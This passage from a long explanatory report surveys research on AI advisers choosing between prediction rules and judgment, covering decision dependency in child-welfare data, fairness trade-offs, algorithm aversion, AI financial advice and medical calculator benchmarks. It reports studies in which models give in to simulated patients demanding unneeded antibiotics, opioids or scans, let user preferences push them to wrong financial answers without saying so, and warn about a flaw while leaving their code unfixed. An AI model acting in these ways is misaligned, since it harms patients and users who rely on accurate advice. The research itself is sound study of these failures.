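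Someone without a suitable rule may ask an AI adviser to build one. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models predict the outcome the decision requires when asked to do this. They studied decision dependency, a problem that arises when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes.

One of their three scenarios concerns calls to a child-welfare hotline. Staff deciding whether to investigate need to know how likely another report is if they do nothing. But the families they investigated in the past also received services, which may have prevented further reports.

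Suppose one group of children has a 60 percent chance of another report without an investigation and a 20 percent chance with one. If staff investigate 90 percent of the group, 24 percent will be reported again (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60). A second group has a 30 percent chance either way. A model trained on these records will rank the second group as riskier, and staff who follow it may stop investigating the children who benefit most.

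One solution is to train the model only on children whom staff did not investigate. This works if the records contain everything relevant that influenced the decision to investigate, but not if, for instance, staff acted on something alarming in a caller's voice that nobody wrote down.

The other scenarios concerned patients' costs without a care program and workers' earnings without job training. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the data and ten sample records, then asked for code. Each model answered 30 times at each of seven levels of help. The table shows the percentage of answers whose code addressed the problem, from the lowest to the highest of the three scenarios:

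| Help in the prompt | Six models tested in August | Five newer models tested in September |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task and data | 0–20% | 2–78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | 51–57% | 99–100% |
| The same, with a brief mention of risk without the intervention | 56–79% | 99–100% |
| The same, with that risk fully defined | 68–78% | 99–100% |
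| Target in mathematical notation, with the necessary assumption | 93–99% | 100% |
| Instruction to train only on untreated cases | 99–100% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and instruction together | 99–100% | 100% |

Without help, the newer models differed greatly from one another and from task to task. These are their successes out of 30:

| Model | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
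| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 30 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the data come from a famous study that researchers often use to discuss this problem. The failures in healthcare may matter less than they seem. Only about 0.9 percent of those records belonged to patients in the program, so leaving them in would usually change the predictions very little. In the child-welfare data, by contrast, staff had investigated about half the cases.

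The models often mentioned the problem without fixing it. GPT-6 Astra mentioned it in 28 of its 30 child-welfare answers but addressed it in the code in none of them. Across the five newer models, 86 of 150 child-welfare answers showed this mismatch, though 63 of those included a warning that the predictions did not show the risk without an investigation. The request was also somewhat ambiguous, since it was for a model of repeat reports that would "inform future screening decisions". A user who read the warning could ask for a different model, but one who only ran the code would get misleading predictions.

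The experiment did not test whether language models notice a poor proxy. In the healthcare scenario, the intended target was cost, the measure Obermeyer and colleagues had criticized. Users may not notice a poor proxy either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favor, and 92 percent of the expert analysts working with them chose that measure.

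### Aims that average accuracy leaves out

Even a rule that predicts the right outcome well may treat people in ways they can reasonably object to. Take two groups of 100 defendants and a score that sorts them into high risk, where 60 percent reoffend, and low risk, where 20 percent do. These rates are the same in both groups, so the score is equally well calibrated for each. If the first group has 50 high-risk members and the second has 25, the results are:

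| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Members who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Members who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| High-risk members who do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms among those who do not reoffend | 33% | 14% |

A harmless member of the first group is more than twice as likely to receive a high-risk label. Equalizing these error rates would generally make the score less well calibrated for at least one group. A court cannot decide which kind of equality to prefer on the basis of accuracy alone.

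People also need to be able to contest a decision. Wang and colleagues argue that this requires an explanation, access to the data and a working way to correct mistakes. Their example is a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, which led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge them.

Some objections to sentencing by predicted risk would apply even if the forecasts were perfect. Retributivists hold that punishment should depend on what a person has done, not on what they are likely to do. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) explains that they generally regard risk-based sentencing as a violation of individual rights and moral autonomy.

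Recht worries about the loss of discretion. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that no actuarial evaluation includes, and the people affected care more about their own case than about the average. For example, a judge might accept a slightly higher risk so that a defendant can keep her job. Recht also warns that professionals who defer too often may lose their expertise. If so, fewer people will be able to notice when a rule has become outdated.

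Wang and colleagues combine objections like these into a general case against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They list seven flaws, including poor proxies, changes in the population and the difficulty of contesting decisions. Another is that even a good prediction may not help someone decide what to do. If a student is likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, for example, tutoring will not keep him enrolled. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each of eight widely used systems, and conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

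Asking developers for that justification is reasonable, but the survey cannot show how common the flaws are, because the researchers chose eight especially consequential systems. Some of the evidence also comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis. Several of their points favor simple rules over complex ones. They cite research in which a formula with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137, and two inputs are much easier for a defendant to check.

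### The same faults in unaided judgment

Defenders of rules can accept most of these objections and reply that unaided judgment has the same faults, which are harder to see. A judge also predicts from past cases that may be out of date, and may be unclear about which outcome to predict. The arithmetic that makes false alarms unequal applies to a judge's forecasts as much as to a formula's. And a retributivist has no reason to prefer a longer sentence based on a judge's hunch about future crimes to one based on a formula.

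The care program provides some evidence for this reply. Doctors decided whether to enroll most of the patients whom the algorithm referred, so they could have corrected its bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent. The doctors' discretion therefore made little difference, although other administrative requirements also affected enrollment.

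Researchers could trace the bias because the algorithm had a stated target and recorded inputs, and its developer could then change the target. Nobody can do that with a doctor's intuition. Recht describes Burgess as hoping to make parole fairer and less political, yet his parole score took account of the ethnicity and national origin of a prisoner's father, according to *Compounding Injustice* (2020). Anyone who reads the score's list of factors can object to that one, but a parole board member could have acted on the same prejudice without writing it down.

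The reply is weaker when a company keeps its formula secret from outsiders. The access Obermeyer and colleagues had to their algorithm's inputs and outputs was unusual. A widely used rule also repeats its mistake for everyone, whereas judges' mistakes vary. The reply also leaves out alternatives to rules and unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, a lottery among qualified applicants when places are scarce.

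These objections give an AI adviser good reasons to question a rule, but little reason to replace it with its own judgment. That judgment could affect as many people as a formula does and be as hard to inspect as a doctor's intuition.

### Legal limits

Laws on score-based advice reflect some of the same concerns. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a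 credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025.

Under Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, a firm giving investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. Its recommendations must then fit the answers. An equal split may be a good way to divide money among five stock funds, but it would not suit someone who needs the money for a house next year.

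### Questions to settle before recommending a rule

Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for people who want to use or challenge a predictive system. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, likewise propose discussing whether a prediction task is legitimate before building a tool for it. An AI adviser needs a shorter list:

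| Question | If the answer is no or unknown |
|---|---|
| Does the decision depend on a prediction, and may the user legally and fairly base it on one? | Explain what else should decide the matter. |
| Does the rule predict the outcome the user cares about? | Name the outcome it does predict, and look for a better rule. |
| Do its predictions show what would happen if the user did nothing, where that is what the user needs to know? | Warn that a low predicted risk may reflect help that people received in the past. |
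| Has anyone recently checked its probabilities on similar people? | Look for an updated version. Use the old one only for ranking, and only if its ranking still holds up. |
| Are its error rates acceptable for each group it affects? | Report the known differences, and leave the choice between kinds of fairness to whoever is accountable for the decision. |
| Can the person see the inputs, correct them and ask for a review? | Advise against using the score as the only basis for a serious decision. |
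| Is there an alternative that does better on these same questions? | Keep the rule as a provisional baseline if its known faults are tolerable, and state them. |

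## Whether language models recommend rules or judgment

A sound rule helps a user only if the adviser recommends it. Language models learn from text written by people, who often resist formulas, so the models may have learned the same resistance. Researchers have tested this by having models choose between human experts and algorithms. Studies of investment advice also provide evidence, because simple investing baselines, such as index funds, are hard to beat.

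### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's prediction to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015. Participants in their experiments bet on either a person's or a statistical model's forecasts of outcomes such as how well students would do. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Bail judges and hiring managers were free to depart from an algorithm's recommendations, and mostly seem to have made results worse when they did.

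In 2019 Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann asked people how much they would trust a qualified human and an algorithm with each of 26 tasks. People trusted the human more with 77 percent of the tasks. This preference was sometimes reasonable, since the list included tasks such as composing a song, which the human may well have done better.

### Trust ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted both experiments for language models. In mid-2024 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with a smaller and a larger model from each of four families.

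The trust ratings covered Castelo's 26 tasks and one of Dietvorst's. Each model rated, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust an algorithm and a human expert with each task. The expert always had a relevant job, such as a probation officer for predicting reoffending. Over 100 repetitions, all eight models gave the experts higher ratings on average. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 points for the larger Llama 3 model, and five models rated the expert higher on every task. The gap narrowed when the prompt called the algorithm an "expert algorithm" and widened when it called it an "LLM agent".

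For the bets, the researchers used six of the tasks, including heart disease and reoffending. They showed the model ten past cases, each with the human's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One predictor was 90 percent accurate and the other 50 percent. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that chose by counting correct answers would have bet on each about equally often.

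Despite their trust ratings, the models favored the algorithm. They bet on it about 70 percent of the time when predicting reoffending and student performance. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53 percent of the time, chose the cardiologist 35 percent, and made no clear choice in the rest. The preference disappeared when the researchers replaced the human with a second algorithm, so it probably came from the labels "human" and "algorithm".

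In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regression results convert into these approximate chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
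| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on the algorithm even when it had done no better than chance and the expert had been right nine times out of ten. The newer models nearly always chose correctly. They may still lean slightly toward algorithms, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

The trust ratings also changed. The newer models' average ratings for experts and algorithms were about equal, except that GPT-5 rated algorithms significantly higher. All six models also rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance. Bo and colleagues suggest that the newer models may reason better, or that newer training text may reflect growing public approval of AI, but they could not test either explanation.

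Other research found that models had improved at this kind of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models ten questions on which people tend to misjudge evidence or probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, while the more advanced Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On questions about preferences, such as choosing between a sure gain and a gamble, more advanced models became less rational and more like people. Comparing two track records is a question about evidence, so the newer models' success with the bets fits the improvement on evidence questions.

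However, these experiments cannot show what a model would advise a user to do. The models gave only a number or a one-word choice, and no user had described a problem or expressed a view. The prompts did not specify the kind of algorithm or whether anyone had validated it. The models also did not have to give up a prediction of their own, so the bets did not test deference.

Betting against the recent record is not always a mistake, either. Suppose that one predictor is right 70 percent of the time in the long run and the other 60 percent, and that their errors are independent. If the expert has been right nine times out of ten and the algorithm five, the evidence favors the expert by a factor of

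$$\left(\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.3}\right)^{9-5} \approx 5.9$$

But in the meta-analysis of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues, the rule clearly outperformed the expert in 64 studies and the expert clearly outperformed the rule in 8, which gives starting odds of 8 to 1 for the rule. Combining the two still favors the rule by roughly 8 to 6. The 2024 models probably did not reason this way, since they rated the experts as more trustworthy. Still, an adviser that always follows the last ten cases could abandon a sound rule after a run of bad luck, much as Dietvorst's participants did.

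### Advice to ordinary savers

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The researchers simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year from age 22 until death or age 89. For each simulated year, they took prompts from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and inserted the simulated person's current figures. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulation then drew that year's investment returns, pay changes and job losses.

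One simulated 26-year-old, who earned $68,810 and had $24,380 in savings, asked how to go out more without sacrificing savings and where to put money as interest rates fell. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund covering three to six months of essential expenses, automatic investments of 15 to 25 percent of gross pay, and low-cost index funds for the long term. In dollars, the advice was to spend $44,378 that year, put $12,445 into diversified stock funds, and add $5,400 to safe assets.

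The advice is close to the baseline of an index fund. A third of the survey's respondents owned no stocks, but nearly everyone who followed the advice in the simulation would own some, mostly through diversified funds. On average, they would hold about 65 percent of their savings in stocks, and that share would decline after about age 45. Some would also hold individual stocks or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, but usually only 2 or 3 percent of their wealth in each. Nearly all would have more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while more than a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less than that. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

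GPT-5.2's saving and spending advice also followed rules of thumb. Thirty-one percent of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10 percent. In retirement, more than 98 percent of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of savings, in line with a rule popular with financial advisers. Almost everyone would withdraw more under the economic model that the researchers used for comparison. When a job loss cut simulated income by about half, recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even for people with enough savings to cut back less.

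GPT-5.2 seldom recommended rebalancing, which means selling some of whatever has grown fastest to restore the intended mix. Suppose someone wants 60 percent in stocks and 40 percent in bonds, and stocks rise 30 percent while bonds stay flat. Stocks now make up 66 percent of the portfolio. Under a simple rule, the investor would sell stocks until they were back to 60 percent. The model mostly advised people where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone, so their portfolios drifted almost exactly with the market.

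A more structured prompt, which supplied complete financial details and asked for professional advice based on lifetime planning, corrected some of these habits. Round numbers became less common and spending after a job loss became steadier, but the portfolios still drifted. An AI adviser may therefore be able to apply a principle but do so only when the user asks in the right terms, which an ordinary user may not know. The average respondent used only 43 words to describe their finances.

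The advice also depended on the user's gender, which a fixed rule could have ignored. It recommended larger shares of diversified stock funds to men than to women. Two thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote, but one third remained when the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or the equivalent for women to otherwise identical prompts.

These results assume that people follow the advice exactly, and the benchmark is an economic model that depends on assumptions about returns and preferences. Even so, the recommended portfolios are an improvement for many respondents. De Silva told Stanford's business school that AI advice is "better than the way many people make decisions".

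### The policy inside the model

A language model can recommend sensible funds and still use a crude method to decide how much each client should put in them. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tried to work out how models make that decision. They invented 1,000 clients with varied ages, incomes, savings, debts, goals, investment timelines and stated risk tolerance, and had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 divide each client's money among 20 products, including stock funds, bonds, gold and a college savings plan.

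For each kind of asset, Ross and Lo fitted a statistical model that predicted the adviser's allocation from the client's profile. Goldberg had used the same approach to imitate clinical psychologists. If the imitation is accurate, it shows which facts influenced the adviser's decisions. Ross and Lo divided the total influence into shares, so that $s_j$ is the share belonging to fact $j$, and measured its concentration with the index

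$$FC = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2$$

The index is $1/k$ when $k$ facts have equal influence (0.1 for ten facts) and 1 when a single fact determines everything. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, stated risk tolerance had 88.2 percent of the influence. The published index is 0.78, which is 0.882 squared, so the other facts together added almost nothing to it. The imitation explained 88 percent of the variation in these allocations, so it described GPT-4o's behavior fairly accurately.

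The share of influence that belonged to risk tolerance in stock allocations varied by model:

| Model | Without web search | With required web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

The newer models used more of the profile, but risk tolerance still mattered most. Web search did not reliably change this. It made portfolios more diversified, but for the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

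Ross and Lo call the pattern "heuristic collapse", but advice can be good even when one factor has most of the influence on it. The client's education goals accounted for 84 percent of the influence on GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, which makes sense because those accounts included the college savings plan. Risk tolerance is also central to portfolio theory, and earlier researchers considered the models' strong response to it broadly appropriate.

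A better argument against the models' policy is that willingness to take risks differs from the ability to bear them. A 70-year-old who calls herself an aggressive investor may need most of her savings within three years. The duty to give suitable advice covers both, so her timeline should be able to outweigh her stated willingness to take risks.

People's answers about risk are also unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) measured how models' advice to a household changes when its risk answer changes and the rest of its profile stays the same. Across 800 households, the recommended share of stocks moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models were therefore fairly consistent when given the same answers, but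 their advice varied because people's answers did.

If the user doesn't state a risk tolerance, the model may assume a default that differs between companies' models. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had older models answer a broker's risk questionnaire as if they were investors. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored as moderate.

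Researchers had checked Dawes's formulas and the HEART score against outcomes, but these studies include no such check of the models' simple rule, "aggressive clients get stocks." Ross and Lo did not measure how the clients would fare, and they argue that no single correct portfolio exists for each client.

A user also cannot inspect the policy. Finding it took 1,000 invented clients and a statistical analysis, and the policy changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. A published rule changes only when somebody revises it, and everyone can see the revision. So an AI adviser that relies mainly on one fact still overrides any validated rule the user could have followed, even if its own policy is just as simple.

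### Comparisons with human advisers

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models. Each adviser and model received descriptions of the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose a portfolio for each client from seven options ranging from low to high risk.

Most versions of the AI advisers chose safer portfolios than the humans did and distinguished less between clients. Under the most cautious version's recommendations, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years (about 3.2 percent a year), compared with £230,700 (about 4.3 percent a year) under the average human recommendation. If the human advisers charged a 1 percent annual fee, their clients' total would fall to about £190,300, almost eliminating the difference. Some newer models recommended more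 risk than the humans, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the humans' overall distribution of choices.

The human advisers' holistic judgment depended partly on who the adviser was, so their choices are not a measure of correct advice. *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), found that advisers who held more stocks themselves had real clients who also held more stocks. These advisers were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Gemini showed a similar bias when prompts included an adviser's personal details, and the bias disappeared when the researchers removed those details.

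The claim that caution barely reduced risk also depends on the time horizon. Under the working paper's assumptions for ten-year periods, moving to the next more cautious portfolio lowered the expected return by about one percentage point a year but volatility by only about a third of a point. That is a poor trade for someone who can wait ten years, but it doesn't show that caution is wrong for someone who may need the money sooner.

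The study did not include a simple mechanical rule, such as a fixed stock share for each age, so it compares two kinds of holistic judgment. The researchers recommend that AI draft the advice and that a qualified professional be able to change it, though someone would have to track whether those changes improve the advice.

### Requests to beat the market

Language models behave very differently when users ask them to pick stocks. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) have collected recommendations every day since August 2025 from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some prompts asked for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over one year, and others asked the model to actively manage an existing portfolio.

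According to *AI managed household portfolios*, Altiorem's summary of the study, ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18 to 20 percent of the money into one of them, the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini typically chose only four or five stocks. Chipmakers made up about 41 percent of the AI portfolios. The selected companies had received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company, and the researchers concluded that media attention was a major influence on the choices. According to ThinkAdvisor, the portfolios became even more concentrated as the models managed them.

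Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points. But they beat stocks of similar size, price relative to book value and recent performance by only 0.6 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The models had mostly bought large technology companies whose prices had been rising. This was risky, since the portfolios tended to move 1.6 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. Actively managed portfolios also replaced 3 to 9 percent of their holdings a day, which would be expensive for a real investor.

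Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. They found that chatbots could outperform the market when people guided and supervised them appropriately, but that the models also made recurring errors, such as relying on outdated or invented information. If a person has to catch those errors, the returns reflect that person's skill as well as the model's.

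GPT-5.2 was among the models in both the stock-picking study and the savings study. It mostly recommended diversified funds when ordinary people asked how to invest, but the models recommended a small collection of popular companies when researchers asked for stocks that would beat an index. The studies differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the request. But Carlin and colleagues' preliminary tests found that the exact wording and tone made no difference, which suggests that the task accounted for the different recommendations.

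In one sense, the models that picked stocks were following the prompt, since an index fund cannot beat its own index. But most professional managers fail to beat the index over long periods, and a user who asks a chatbot to do so may not know this. An adviser that deferred to the baseline would explain this record and recommend the fund before naming any stocks. A model's opinion of index funds doesn't show whether it would do this, just as the 2024 models' trust ratings didn't show how they would bet.

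### When the user objects

An adviser may recommend a rule at first and abandon it when the user complains. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated emergency visits in *SycoEval-EM*. They gave 19 language models explicit medical guidelines, then had another model play a patient who kept asking for something the guidelines advised against. One patient wanted antibiotics after eight days of sinus symptoms, but the guideline reserved them for symptoms that were severe, had lasted at least ten days or had worsened after improving.

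Each conversation lasted ten exchanges. The patients expressed fear, cited friends or other doctors, challenged the doctor's judgment, insisted that the treatment was standard, or mentioned supposed studies. None of these tactics added a medical fact that would have justified an exception.

The models gave in to patients in 36 percent of the 1,425 conversations. Seven models gave in less than 10 percent of the time, including two that never did, while six gave in more than half the time, including one that always did. Newer and larger models were not consistently more resistant. Patients obtained an unnecessary CT scan in 44 percent of the conversations about one, antibiotics in 38 percent and opioids in 27 percent. All five tactics succeeded 35 to 39 percent of the time, so citing another doctor or a study worked about as well as simple persistence.

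The models that never gave in were right every time, because no patient in this test had a good reason for an exception. They might also have refused a patient who had one. If a patient reveals new symptoms while arguing, the model may be right to change its recommendation. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier simulations in which patients revealed their cases over several turns, because it was unclear whether the model was responding to the patient's belief, to new information or to disagreement in general.

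In finance, a user's preferences can influence a model more than open disagreement does. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, asked models questions about companies' financial reports, which had known answers. In some tests, the user rejected the model's answer or proposed a wrong one. In others, the prompt included invented beliefs, preferences and past behavior of the user that favored a wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on one set of questions:

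| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | Preferences favor a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

Direct objections had no effect on GPT-5.2's answers, but its accuracy fell by more than a third when the prompt described the user's preferences. Most of its wrong answers did not mention that the preferences had affected the result. Using another model to remove the biased material raised its accuracy to 67 percent, still well below the original 87 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, however, kept its accuracy on a second set of questions when the preferences appeared in the prompt.

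This is a particular danger in investment advice, because a good adviser must consider what the client wants. A client's preference for low risk is a legitimate reason to recommend fewer stocks, but their belief that Nvidia will keep rising is not a reason to forecast that it will. An adviser that treats the belief as another preference to satisfy will replace the baseline with the client's hunch.

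A conversation with a chatbot can reinforce a user's mistaken hunch even if the user never objects. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about a financial misconception they held, while a comparison group did an unrelated task. When the researchers told the chatbot only to discuss the misconception, 27.6 percent of people became noticeably more convinced of their misconception, compared with 10.8 percent of the comparison group. When the researchers told the chatbot to correct the misconception, this increase disappeared, and people's belief fell by about 49 points more than in the comparison group, on a scale from −100 to 100.

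The chatbot may have failed to push back because the model's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o about the same misconceptions, its answers sometimes supported them and sometimes contradicted them.

None of these experiments had a named expert object to a validated prediction rule. The closest evidence, from the simulated patients who cited other doctors, concerns treatment guidelines. An officer who tells an AI adviser that an experienced psychiatrist disagrees with a parole score would put similar pressure on the adviser, but the psychiatrist might know something the score omits. The adviser would have to ask what that was before deciding whether to change its recommendation.

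## Having the model read and the formula decide

A user's complaints are less likely to change a rule's output when a program, rather than the language model, computes it. The model reads the file and finds the facts, while ordinary code adds up the points and looks up the category. This follows Meehl's separation of collecting information from combining it, with the model filling in the form as a nurse or clinician would. An adviser that works this way has to choose a rule, check that it applies to the case, extract the inputs, calculate the result and report it. Researchers have mostly studied these steps with medical calculators, the scores and formulas that doctors use to estimate risks and doses.

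### Choosing a rule and checking its scope

Users often don't name the rule they need. A doctor may ask, without mentioning the HEART score, whether a patient with chest pain can go home. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. The question named the calculator in 1,048 cases. In most of the others, it gave only a goal, such as assessing stroke risk, and the case needed several calculators.

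Zhao and colleagues' best system drew up a shortlist of calculators and had a model choose from it. On a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary choices, the system scored 99.6 out of 100 when the question named the calculator and 60.0 when the case needed several unnamed ones. The share of correct final results fell from 80 to 60 percent. These figures do not isolate the effect of leaving out the name, because the second group of cases also required more calculators. The kinds of error also differed: when the question named the calculator, 99 percent of the errors the researchers counted came from misreading or wrongly converting the inputs, while in the other group 79 percent came from choosing the wrong set of calculators.

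People also find it difficult to choose the right calculator. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested people and models on choosing a calculator for each of 100 clinical situations. Two human annotators averaged 79.5 percent, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66 percent. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedMCP-Calc*, compared 23 models on a harder test of 118 vaguely worded tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the highest share of the required calculators, 67 percent. GPT-5 had drafted the list of required calculators and the researchers had reviewed it, so some choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable alternatives.

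A calculator gives a number for anyone whose data it receives, including people it was never meant for. The PERC rule for lung clots, for example, is only for patients whom a doctor already considers unlikely to have one, and that condition is not among its eight items. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a system based on GPT-4 apply 16 common calculators to 698 notes from emergency departments at Yale. Physicians reviewed the five patients with the most severe predicted risks for each calculator and judged 80.6 percent eligible for it, 10.6 percent ineligible and the rest partly eligible. These rates could differ for patients at lower risk, whom the physicians did not review.

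A patient can also be eligible for a rule that was not designed for the decision being made. *Clinical risk calculators informing the decision to admit* starts from the hypothesis that many calculators doctors use to decide on admission were not derived for that purpose. An adviser's library should therefore store each rule's population and purpose along with its formula, so the adviser can check that both fit before it calculates.

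### Recalling the formula, calculating and reading

The usual test of the later steps is *MedCalc-Bench*, a set of patient descriptions with questions about 55 popular medical calculators. Of these calculators, 19 add up points and 36 apply an equation. Answers from an equation may be off by up to 5 percent, but point scores must be exact. On one public leaderboard, the best models answered only about 35 percent of the questions correctly without special tools.

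In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) argues that most of this difficulty has little to do with understanding patients. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered 52 percent of 1,100 questions correctly when it had to remember the formulas. With the formula and scoring rules in the prompt, it answered 81.5 percent correctly. Adding step-by-step guidance raised this to 82 percent.

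That left 198 wrong answers. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those questions to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a stronger model that could also search the web and use other tools. It solved 140. If it would also have solved everything the weaker model got right, its overall accuracy would be 94.7 percent. Of the 58 questions it missed, 19 seemed to have faulty answer keys or scoring and 10 were ambiguous. Counting those 29 as correct raises the overall accuracy to 97.4 percent.

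The audit attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and 3 to 5 to reading the case. The formula figure is the most reliable, because it comes from changing only the prompt. The arithmetic estimate comes from comparing two models, one of which had extra tools and may have read the cases better.

Many of the misreadings involved dates. When a description covered several hospital stays, models sometimes took a value from the wrong stay. Models also recalled a valid version of a formula, but not the one used in the benchmark, such as the 2009 equation for kidney function instead of the 2021 one.

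A correct final answer can hide such mistakes. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, graded the steps of each calculation as well as its result. According to Krohn-Grimberghe's summary of published scores, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7 to 43.6 percent.

Code avoids arithmetic slips, but it repeats a programming mistake for every patient. The audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. Because of a misspelled variable name, one gave no points for liver disease to any patient who had it. Another converted fentanyl patch doses with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4. Anyone who builds a calculator into an adviser should first test it on worked examples from the original publication.

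A model that can run code will not always do so. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 ran code only 0.06 times per task on average. Claude Opus 4.5 ran it about four times per task but rarely looked up a formula, and only 34 percent of its calculations were correct. It is safer to design the system so that every result must come from the calculator.

### Applying each item's definition

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, tested this design on hospital documents for 255 heart patients in Berlin. The test covered a stroke risk score, a bleeding risk score (HAS-BLED) and the heart surgery score EuroSCORE II. Six language models either calculated the scores alone or only extracted the facts for a program to calculate them. When they only extracted facts, the models used either expert-written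 definitions of each item or passages the system retrieved from the medical literature. Specialists determined the correct scores by reviewing the same documents.

| Method | Agreement on risk category (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model extracts using expert definitions, code calculates | 0.78 | 0.89 |
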